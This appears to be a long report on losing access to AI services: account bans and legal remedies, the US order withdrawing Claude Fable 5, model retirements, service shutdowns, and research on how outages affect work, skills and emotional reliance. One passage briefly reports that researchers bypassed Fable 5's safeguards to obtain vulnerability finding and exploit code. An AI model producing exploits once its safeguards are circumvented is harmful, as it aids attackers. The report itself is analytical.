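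The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search features averaged 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. In October 2025, Anthropic put its own EU audience well below the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. These rules require it to assess and reduce systemic risks and undergo yearly independent audits.

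The designation will probably do little for someone appealing against a ban. The DSA gives users of online platforms the right to an internal complaint and to out-of-court dispute settlement, but a search engine is a separate category. An auditor or the Commission could still examine whether OpenAI's enforcement system puts users' fundamental rights at risk, which might improve the system over time.

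The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is potentially more useful because it does not depend on whether anything was public. It restricts decisions made by software alone that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, so the GDPR does not require a human to approve every ban in advance. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

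Whether this right applies depends on how significantly losing the chatbot affects the user and whether a human actually reviewed the decision. A freelance developer whose income stops has a much better case than someone who used the chatbot for recipes. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and found that the human role had been little more than symbolic. On that reasoning, a provider could not rely on a reviewer who simply confirms whatever the software flags.

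The GDPR's right to a copy of one's personal data is simpler to use. The company normally has one month to respond, and it can extend that by two months for complex requests. The right lasts after a ban for as long as the company holds the data, so a banned user should ask soon, before the company deletes it as a matter of routine. A request will not restore access, but it may recover conversations that the user can't export.

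### Legal rights in the United States

US users have much weaker protection. No general federal law requires a private company to give reasons or hear an appeal before it closes an account. Anthropic may suspend or permanently end access without prior notice, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an independent summary. Courts have dismissed many lawsuits by banned social media users, often under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from various claims over moderation. It is less clear how courts would apply these precedents to a chatbot.

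A US user can complain to the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general if a provider has misled customers, for example by advertising an appeal process that it doesn't operate. A complaint to either is unlikely to restore an individual account quickly. California's privacy law gives residents a right to a copy of their personal information, normally within 45 days, and several other states have similar laws. California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, cover decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and health care, so they probably would not apply to an ordinary chatbot ban.

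### Notice and human review before every ban

Users who have lost accounts often demand both a warning and a human review before any ban. A warning lets the user supply facts the provider doesn't have, such as the contract that permits the freelance developer to test a client's website. A reviewer can catch an obvious misreading or a software fault. But a reviewer who sees only the flagged requests may make the same mistake as the classifier. Anthropic told Belo that its team had checked the evidence, but the ban still seems to have been wrong.

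Providers can reasonably reply that warnings help some abusers. Someone copying a model could use a day's notice to copy as much as possible, and someone using a stolen card could run up a larger bill. People with many fake accounts could compare the warnings to work out which behaviour triggers detection. These are good reasons to suspend accounts without notice for large-scale copying, payment fraud and serious crime, but not for a mild breach or when a user's age is uncertain.

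The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to warn people who frequently post manifestly illegal material before suspending them for it. This is workable partly because the platform can remove each illegal post in the meantime. A chatbot provider can similarly refuse individual requests while keeping the account open.

Reviewing every ban in advance would have taken Anthropic about 1,050 full-time staff in the first half of 2026, which is a strong objection to doing so. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals it reported for that period, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 133,000 hours, or roughly 150 people working full time for six months. If clearer notices tripled the number of appeals, Anthropic would need about 440 people. It could afford that, so the volume of appeals does not justify deciding them by software alone.

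### Schemes between an instant ban and full review

A provider can reduce the harm of a mistaken flag while still restricting a suspected abuser's access. The options differ mainly in what a legitimate user keeps while waiting for a decision.

| Scheme | What a legitimate user keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning with time to respond | Full access | A real abuser can continue |
| Block on the flagged activity only | Everything else | An abuser may switch to another method |
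| Read-only access | History and export | Running work stops |
| Delay for long-standing accounts | Full access for a day or so | Criminals can buy or take over old accounts |
| Suspension of one member, not the organisation | Colleagues' access | Doesn't work if the organisation is a front |
| Quick human review of appeals | Nothing until the appeal succeeds | Needs staff at all hours |

Read-only access should be the default for most suspensions. Most misuse of a chatbot requires new answers, which a read-only account can't get. The user could still open old conversations, copy notes and prepare an appeal. Anthropic provides part of this access through its export for banned users. The exceptions are accounts that contain illegal files, and accounts that an intruder may control, since read-only access would let the intruder keep reading private conversations.

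A short delay before suspending long-standing accounts would help most with errors like the one on 5 June. Within two hours of opening the incident, OpenAI announced that it had wrongly suspended accounts. If its software had waited 24 hours before suspending established customers, engineers might have found the fault before most of those customers lost access. Stolen accounts would need an exception, because an intruder can do a lot of damage in a day. Free users with new accounts would get less protection, which is unfair to those who have done nothing wrong, but fake accounts are most common in that group.

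Providers could also treat a new detection rule like any other risky software change. They could first run it without banning anyone and have staff check a sample of the accounts it flags. Once the rule is active, the system could automatically pause bans if their rate rises suddenly. If a faulty rule doubled Anthropic's average of 44 bans a minute for three hours, it would wrongly close about 7,900 accounts. The pause would sometimes interrupt a legitimate purge of fake accounts, so engineers would need a quick way to lift it.

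Providers can explain suspensions better without revealing how detection works. The person who complained in June asked OpenAI for the policy category, the approximate time and the product involved. That would usually be enough for someone to find the relevant conversation or realise that a colleague had used the account. The same details could help a group with thousands of accounts test which methods escape detection, so a provider could withhold the time and product where it has evidence of coordination. A customer with one account and a long payment history would learn very little about how to evade a ban.

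Blocking only the flagged activity would help the freelance developer most. The provider's software could stop the security test at 4 a.m. and let the other jobs finish. The developer would lose one job instead of the whole night's work, and could send the client's written permission to a reviewer in the morning.

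## Models withdrawn by government order or company decision

When a government or a company withdraws a model for everyone, users can't get it back by appealing, as they might after a wrongful ban. In June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off its best public model three days after launching it.

### The US order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only selected organisations could use it for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a US government order covering both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, forbade Anthropic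 to give any foreign national access without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times.

Lutnick used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. These rules can also treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so blocking connections from other countries would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

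Customers had a few hours' notice at most. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) sent Fable 5 a test message about once a minute that evening and lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The error message recommended Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. If the freelance developer's agents had been using Fable 5 that night, every later request would have failed unless the software could switch models automatically. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day but kept the other Claude models.

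The government gave little explanation. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. The company had an interest in that result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

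Testing Fable 5 with the government before release did not protect Anthropic's customers. A person close to the company told Freifeld that officials had tested the model and approved its release. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, testified in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment and had not needed review by other departments. The order's legal basis is disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is a stretch to call giving someone access to a model's answers an export of the technology, because that person never gets the model's weights or code.

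### Who lost access, and how they coped

The order also affected people whose work the US government had reason to support. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of US companies and security specialists from partner countries. British MP Alistair Carns wrote that hospitals had been piloting the model, according to CXM (2026). However, a pilot is much easier to interrupt than routine care.

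Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its complaint described Fable 5 as integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). This claim is hard to accept at face value, because the model had been available for only three days and Opus 4.8 still worked. Legion also argued that it was losing competitive ground, but any rival that used Fable 5 had also lost access to it.

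Some users found the older models a poor substitute. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that its writer had to stop a development project because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. Even where the substitute was good enough, a business could not always switch at once. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised customers to find every internal tool that could call the models and to check whether their contracts, data rules and testing procedures allowed the replacement.

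Most businesses could probably manage with Opus 4.8. *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* (Wright, 2026) reports August data showing that Fable 5 brought in only 11% of Anthropic's revenue from businesses, far less than Opus 4.8. The main reason was its price, although the order may also have put some customers off. If the government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw Opus 4.8 instead, many more companies would have had to change how they worked.

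According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded their subscriptions between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June. That deadline fell ten days before the government lifted the controls, so subscribers had to choose between taking the refund and waiting for the model without knowing when the controls would end.

### How Fable 5 returned

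On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. The public had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days, six times as long as it had been available.

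Anthropic had also added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests instead. A customer who had tested Fable 5 in June therefore had reason to test it again.

Under new terms, subscribers could at first spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 for one week, and would then have to pay for each use. Anthropic extended this period to 12 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. From 20 July it included the model in its more expensive plans, while subscribers on other plans continued to pay for use and received a one-time $100 credit (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026, *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*).

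Customers can't rule out a second withdrawal. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 because it believed OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. Its order covered the data of people in Italy, so OpenAI could comply by blocking ChatGPT there while keeping it available everywhere else. Economists later used the sudden block to study programmers' productivity.

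In April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI gave users more information about their data, a way to object to its use in training, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. The Italian block lasted longer than the withdrawal of Fable 5, but for much of that time users could see what OpenAI had to do. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress were still asking on 18 June what criteria the American government would use to restore access to Fable 5.

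### Planned retirement

Most withdrawals are routine retirements of old models. According to Anthropic, the cost and complexity of offering models rise roughly in proportion to their number, because each model needs its own servers. The company has historically announced the retirement of most models about a year after their release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. A customer who builds a product on a new model will therefore probably have to replace the model fairly soon.

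How much notice customers get before a model is retired depends on how they access it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for models on its API, while an older version, *Model Deprecations*, generally promised six months. *Deprecation notice* reproduces an email in which OpenAI gave developers three to six months for a group of older models. Google's documentation in 2025 promised at least two weeks for preview versions of Gemini. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* also gives two weeks. The table compares these promises with recent retirements, including two in ChatGPT described by AI CERTs and by Vaughan (2026) in *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave*.

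| Where the customer uses the model | Notice |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days |
| OpenAI's API | Three to six months for a group of models in 2026 |
| Google's Gemini API | At least two weeks for preview models (2025) |
| ChatGPT | 15 days for GPT-4o, or 64 for enterprise customers; 90 days for o3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 11 days for one model in June 2026; 32 days for six models in September |
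| DigitalOcean | 14 days |

API customers usually get more notice than app users because their software asks for a model by name and stops working when that model is gone. An app gives the user a different model instead. That may be fine for someone who wants a recipe, but two weeks' notice was very little for people attached to GPT-4o. A model can stay on the API long after it leaves the app. According to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the Claude app on 15 May 2026 but was due to stay on the API until at least late September.

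An intermediary can also drop a model before its maker does. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would drop Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September, several weeks before the earliest retirement date Anthropic had given for its API. *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (GitHub, 2026) gave 11 days' notice, GitHub's shortest in the table. The clinic also gets its model through an intermediary. Anthropic emails API customers who use a model that is about to retire, so the vendor would be told, but the doctors would hear of the change only from the vendor.

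### What migration involves

Changing the model's name in the software takes minutes, but users then have to find out whether the new model does the job as well. It may write longer answers, use a different format, refuse different requests or follow instructions more literally, and prompts adjusted over months for the old model may no longer work well. For example, Vaughan writes that programmers who chose o3 for its style of reasoning have to check whether its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, reasons similarly.

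Suppose the clinic's vendor has 300 old consultations that it is allowed to use for testing. It runs them through the new model, and a clinician spends ten minutes comparing each draft with the approved note. The comparison takes 50 hours of the clinician's time, which is manageable in 60 days but difficult in 11. It should reveal a serious problem, such as missing drug doses in one note out of 20, but could easily miss a small decline in overall quality.

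Developers can avoid a sudden failure by using an alias, a general name that the provider redirects to a newer model. Private DevOps, a consultancy, warns that this replaces an obvious failure with one that is easy to miss. A program that requests an exact version stops working when the provider retires that version. With an alias, the program keeps running, but its output may change overnight. The exact version is safer for the clinic because, with an alias, the doctors would be correcting drafts from a model that nobody had tested.

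### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, so retirement is reversible in principle. The company hopes to make past models available again in some form one day, and it has extended access to Claude Opus 3 beyond its retirement.

The promise has little practical value for most users so far, since they can't use weights that Anthropic hasn't released. It also doesn't oblige the company to restore any particular model by any date. Anthropic advises people to keep a model's limited lifespan in mind when they relate to it. This advice is sensible but hard to follow for someone who talks to the same chatbot every night.

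### When a company closes the whole service

Companies normally replace a retired model with a newer one, but when they close a service, its users may get no replacement. About 1.5 million people had used Woebot, a chatbot that guided them through exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, before Woebot Health shut the app on 30 June 2025. The company's founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

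Woebot's maker announced the shutdown date in advance, so users had time to look for an alternative. But no other service took over its users, and a general chatbot would not have reproduced Woebot's exercises, most of which followed scripts. When any health app closes, users may want a copy of their records for themselves or a therapist, and they may want the company to delete the data it still holds. They need to arrange this while the company still has staff, because a legal right to a copy is hard to use after that.

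Embodied, the maker of a $799 children's robot called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Moxie depended on the company's servers and would have stopped talking without them. Embodied then helped release free software that let owners run a replacement server at home. Owners needed some technical skill and an OpenAI account to generate the conversation, so the robot still depended on an AI provider.

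### What helps when spare servers don't

Spare servers protect against broken machines, but they run the same model for the same company, so a government order or company decision to withdraw the model removes it from all of them. Customers would have lost Fable 5 on 12 June even if all of Anthropic's servers had been working.

An account with a second provider helps more, though the two providers may be less independent of each other than they seem. Thomas and colleagues report that in the same month as the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the US government's request. A European company that relies on one American provider and keeps another in reserve could lose both if US policy changed. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, argues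 that businesses should reduce their most critical dependencies instead of trying to replace all American technology.

An open-weight model gives the strongest protection against withdrawal. Its developer publishes the weights, so users can download a copy and run it on their own machines. The developer can't retire that copy or lock the user out of it, and it will still work if the developer goes bankrupt. A government could make using it illegal, but could not switch it off through the developer. The largest models need a group of expensive GPUs, but a model with 30 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes and can run on a good desktop computer. The clinic might reasonably keep a small model for rough drafts, as long as it has tested the model and someone maintains it.

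Notice and portable data are cheaper, and they work best together. With sixty days' notice and copies of the prompts, code and test cases, the freelance developer can move to another model. An order that takes effect the same evening leaves no time for notice, so the copies have to exist already. The person who talks to a chatbot at night can export the conversations every month or so and give the important parts to another chatbot, instead of explaining the past year again.

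## What interruptions do to people's work

When an AI service fails, people have to do the same jobs without it for a few hours. This gives researchers a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes people's circumstances almost at random. Comparing the output of heavy AI users with that of other people can mislead, because the two groups may differ in skill or enthusiasm. An outage removes access for reasons unrelated to any particular user, so a fall in output is good evidence that people were relying on the service.

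Controlled experiments are harder to run than they used to be. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that its experiments on programmers' productivity suffered from poor compliance and from selection in which tasks entered the study. An outage is a natural experiment that nobody can opt out of, but *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that natural experiments often lack detailed data on individual tasks, so researchers may see that output fell without seeing why.

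Heavy demand causes some outages, and outages are more common during working hours, so a careful study compares output during each outage with output at the same time of day on other days. Researchers also rarely know who was using the failed service, and averaging over everyone understates the effect on users. If 40% of a group use the service and their output halves, the group's output falls by only 20%. The measured effect shrinks further when users switch to another provider, and some users only postpone their work and catch up later.

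### Trading software

People who write automated trading programs are easy to study because a public blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, records each new program they release and the trades it makes. Wu, who compiled the outage archive, followed 8,997 addresses, or accounts, on the Ethereum blockchain. One firm may own several addresses. The table shows how the number of addresses releasing new trading programs after an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI compares with the usual rate.

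| Day | Share of the usual rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

A figure of 0.67 means that for every three addresses that would normally release a program that day, two do. The confidence interval is compatible with a true fall of between 8% and 51%, but not easily with no fall at all. The interval for the third day includes 1, which would mean no change, so the apparent rebound could be chance.

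Taken at face value, the daily estimates add up to a loss of about 0.85 of a normal day's releases over the first three days, and the rebound on the fourth recovers roughly a quarter of that. Wu estimates that releases over the four days together are 15% below normal, with an interval from almost zero to 31%. The second dip may come from outages that interrupt developers while they are still writing code, which would delay releases planned for later in the week. Outages during final testing would delay releases planned for the same day.

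Most disruptions are shorter than eight hours. Wu's model assumes that every extra hour lowers releases by the same percentage, so the ratio on the day itself is

ratio = 0.67^(h ÷ 8),

where h is the length in hours. A three-hour disruption would then reduce releases by about 14%. Since most of these disruptions are partial, a complete outage of the same length would probably do more damage.

Wu cannot see which AI tools anyone used, so the link to AI is an inference, but a fairly good one, because the same people's releases of all kinds of programs, most unrelated to trading, hardly changed (0.94 of the usual rate, interval including 1). Allowing for simultaneous cloud failures did not change the result. The evidence from a second blockchain, Base, is weaker. The number of operators releasing trading programs there was 12% lower two days after an eight-hour disruption, but hourly releases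 did not fall during outages across all AI providers.

Programs already in use kept trading during outages. Arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences between markets, ran at 0.99 times their usual rate (interval 0.96 to 1.02). These programs act within milliseconds, but a request to an AI model in the cloud takes seconds, so they can't consult one before each trade. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which come in bursts when prices move, were less common during outages, and Wu could not establish why.

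The outages did limited damage because these programs were built with AI but did not need it to run. The clinic is more vulnerable because its software needs a model for every note.

### Programmers in Italy in 2023

Italy's order against ChatGPT let economists study a longer interruption, though with much weaker models than today's. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used data on more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block began and the four after.

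During the first two working days without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, the reported bugs and small tasks that make up much of a project's routine work. The share of them who closed an issue on a given day fell by 0.8 percentage points from its normal level of about 2%, although this result is only weakly significant.

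One explanation is that beginners had been accepting wrong answers and then spending time dealing with the consequences. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite research in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may instead have distracted beginners. Either way, the finding is a poor guide to what a junior programmer would lose now, when models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

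The Italian results also depend on what researchers measure. Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that Italian users published fewer software releases on the first two working days of the block and then recovered. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same block with 88,022 GitHub users and concluded that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. Many programmers may have lost very little, because GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard still worked in Italy and searches for VPNs rose sharply.

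Investors expected more serious harm. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the block than those of less exposed ones. The difference reflects what investors feared, which could have included a long ban or further regulation. It doesn't measure how much work went undone.

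### Support agents and investors

Workers may keep some of the benefit of AI after it stops working. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on human customer-support agents who had an AI assistant that suggested replies. Those who had used it for several months kept their faster pace when it failed. Besanson and Todeschini report that the assistant had originally raised the number of problems resolved per hour by about 14% among 5,179 agents, with novices gaining most.

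The support agents had presumably learned good replies from the assistant and could reuse them, since customers tend to have the same problems. Programmers can't reuse old code in the same way when each job needs something new, which may be why releases of trading software fell while the support agents kept working. However, the support study first appeared in 2023, and its assistant only made suggestions. An agent who supervises software that answers customers by itself gets much less practice at answering them.

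The weakest workers probably lose the most in an outage, at least until they have learned from the tool. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The lowest-rated fifth of agents gained the most from an AI assistant, while customers' ratings of the best agents fell. The experiment did not measure how the agents' skills changed in the long run.

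Several studies have used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares fell during outages, especially in companies with fresh news. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10% during eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. The decline did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, so people were probably using ChatGPT to digest information before trading, not to place the trades.

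*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) looked only at retail investors, people trading their own money, during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. For each share, it compared five-minute periods during an outage with the same times on the previous five trading days. Retail volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. If some investors switched to another chatbot, these figures understate their reliance on AI in general.

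Less trading is not necessarily a loss. He found that prices were about 9% less volatile during outages and that trading became slightly cheaper, which suggests that ChatGPT had been leading many small investors to make the same trades. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes related evidence that retail trades followed a measure of AI sentiment after ChatGPT's release, but not during outages. By contrast, *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found that share prices absorbed information more slowly when ChatGPT was down. These studies all show that investors used ChatGPT, but their findings differ on whether the market benefited.

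### What agents change

Most of this evidence comes from a time when people asked a chatbot for help and did the rest themselves. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers, shows how much programming has changed since then. Autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines, raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%.

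These gains give a rough idea of how much work is now lost in an outage. If developers lost all their AI tools and returned to their original pace, commits would fall by 29% for someone who had gained 40% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4), and by 64% for someone who had gained 180% (1 − 1 ÷ 2.8). The number of projects would fall by a third. The fall in projects is a better measure of the harm, because many commits are small steps that never become a finished product.

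Some developers could not return to their original pace, because they now do work they never learned to do by hand. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses almost 7.8 million commits made with Claude Code to study how agents let developers write in programming languages they have not mastered. Someone who has built half a program this way can't easily finish it during an outage, or even check whether the finished half is right.

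An interruption can also destroy work already done. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, lists sessions that the tools failed to save, tasks that could not resume from a checkpoint, and agents that lost track of earlier decisions. For a freelance developer who runs agents overnight, a half-finished job with no record of what the agent changed may be worse than one that never started.

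Agents make an outage more disruptive while it lasts, but they can also make it easier to catch up afterwards. A person who loses eight hours has to find another eight, but a developer can run several agents at once when the service returns, if the provider's usage limits allow it. This helps only with work whose deadline has not passed.

### What people expect to lose

People may not know how much they rely on AI until they lose access to it. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers followed knowledge workers through four days without chatbots and then interviewed them. The break exposed gaps in how they worked and changed how they thought about the tools. Unlike people caught by an outage, though, the participants had agreed to the break and could prepare for it.

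In the survey by Besanson and Todeschini, 15.3% of respondents expected a significant impact at work and 34.1% in their personal lives, but this evidence is weaker than the precise figures imply. The 15.3% is 26 of 170 people, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 10% to 21%. Respondents could answer only yes or no, so their answers don't show whether they would lose an hour a week or be unable to work at all. They came from a paid online panel, and the 170 were selected from 300 respondents because they had answered two unrelated questions about accuracy.

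The percentages may even be wrong. In the same paper, Besanson and Todeschini report that the share of people who call accuracy extremely important is 15.3 percentage points higher for work than for personal life. With a looser definition of importance, the gap is 34.1 points. To the decimal, these are the same numbers as the shares of people expecting a significant impact. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely. The survey is therefore a poor basis for concluding that people depend on AI more at home than at work.

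### Whether people can still do the work by hand

Output can fall during an outage both because people lose the tool and because they have lost skill since they began using it. Suppose a developer used to finish 10 tasks a week, now finishes 15 with AI, and would finish only 8 without it. A week-long outage would reduce the developer's output by 7 tasks. Five of those are the gain from AI, and the other 2 are due to lost skill. Outage studies measure only the total, so they can overstate how much AI has improved people's work.

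*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises two 2025 studies that directly measured performance without AI. In the first, by Bastani and colleagues, students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the difference. The lower scores reflect a failure to learn something new rather than the loss of an established skill.

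The other study, by Budzyń and colleagues, is more worrying because it concerned experienced professionals. After 12 weeks of using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, 19 doctors detected them 21% less often when working without it, for example in 22 patients out of 100 instead of 28. Although the group was small and a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients, this is a large decline for such a short period.

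Skills don't all fade at the same rate. Park and colleagues report that in older research, airline pilots kept their manual flying skills well but got worse at the mental tasks that automation had taken over completely. If office work is similar, people may still type, format and calculate competently after a year with AI but find it harder to plan a piece of work or notice what is missing.

The effect of interruptions on people's work is hard to study, as one small experiment shows. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) asked 24 students to write an essay with no AI, limited AI or unlimited AI. The essays were of similar quality. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. With groups this small, the experiment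 could have detected only a very large difference in quality, and the researchers didn't test the students without AI afterwards.

Worse AI advice can also expose a lack of skill, and it may be harder to cope with than an outage, when people at least know they are working without AI help. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. When the quality of AI advice dropped during a series of chess problems, people's performance fell sharply and then partly recovered as they adapted.

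Park and colleagues also used a simulation to ask whether occasional failures might preserve skill. Their model treats skill as a number H between 0 and 1, which changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

D is the share of work that people hand to AI, α is the speed of learning, and β is the speed of forgetting. The small number ε lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The first part of the equation represents practice, which shrinks as people delegate more, and the second represents forgetting, which grows. In another equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others delegate too.

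The table shows the skill level at which the simulated population settled when AI performed at 0.9 on the same scale.

| Share of time AI is unavailable | Skill level |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 |
| 5% | 0.160 |
| 12% | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.278 |
| 25% | 0.346 |

In a simulation by Park and colleagues, skill was 2.7 times as high when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time as when it was always available. They built the assumption that practice preserves skill into their equation, so the simulation can't prove it. There is also little evidence for the exact numbers. They fitted the speed of forgetting to a single result from each of several studies, and any model of this type could match those results. They describe the model's most dramatic prediction, that skill suddenly collapses once AI passes a certain level, as a hypothesis.

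Even if the simulation is right, real outages are too rare to help much. The main AI services are available more than 99% of the time. If skill rises linearly between the first two rows of the table, 1% unavailability would raise it only from 0.127 to about 0.134. Planned practice works much better in the model. In a simulation where AI failed 5% of the time, doing 20% of tasks without AI raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305.

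If AI makes someone 50% more productive, practising without it one day in five reduces weekly output by about 7% (from 7.5 days' worth of unaided work to 7). If it makes them 180% more productive, the loss is about 13%. Few employers will accept that for every task, and a freelance developer may not be able to afford it. It makes more sense to practise only the jobs that can't wait until the service comes back, such as repairing a client's website when it goes down.

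## What interruptions do to emotional support and health care

Someone who needs comfort at two in the morning can't put it off until an outage ends, as people often can with work.

### How many people rely on chatbots emotionally

Strong emotional reliance on chatbots seems to be uncommon. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The first used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional signs, such as affectionate language or requests for support. The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 people who used ChatGPT's voice feature very heavily. Most of them showed these signs rarely or never. Only the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

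The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies from heavy users and from a random sample of voice users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Both groups were sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, and the heavy users were slightly more distressed by them.

The second study was a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Those who used it longest became more emotionally dependent on it and socialised less with other people. The trial assigned people to voice or text and to different topics, but they chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum. Loneliness may therefore have led to heavy use, rather than heavy use to loneliness. More than 60% of the 2,539 recruits also did not complete the study.

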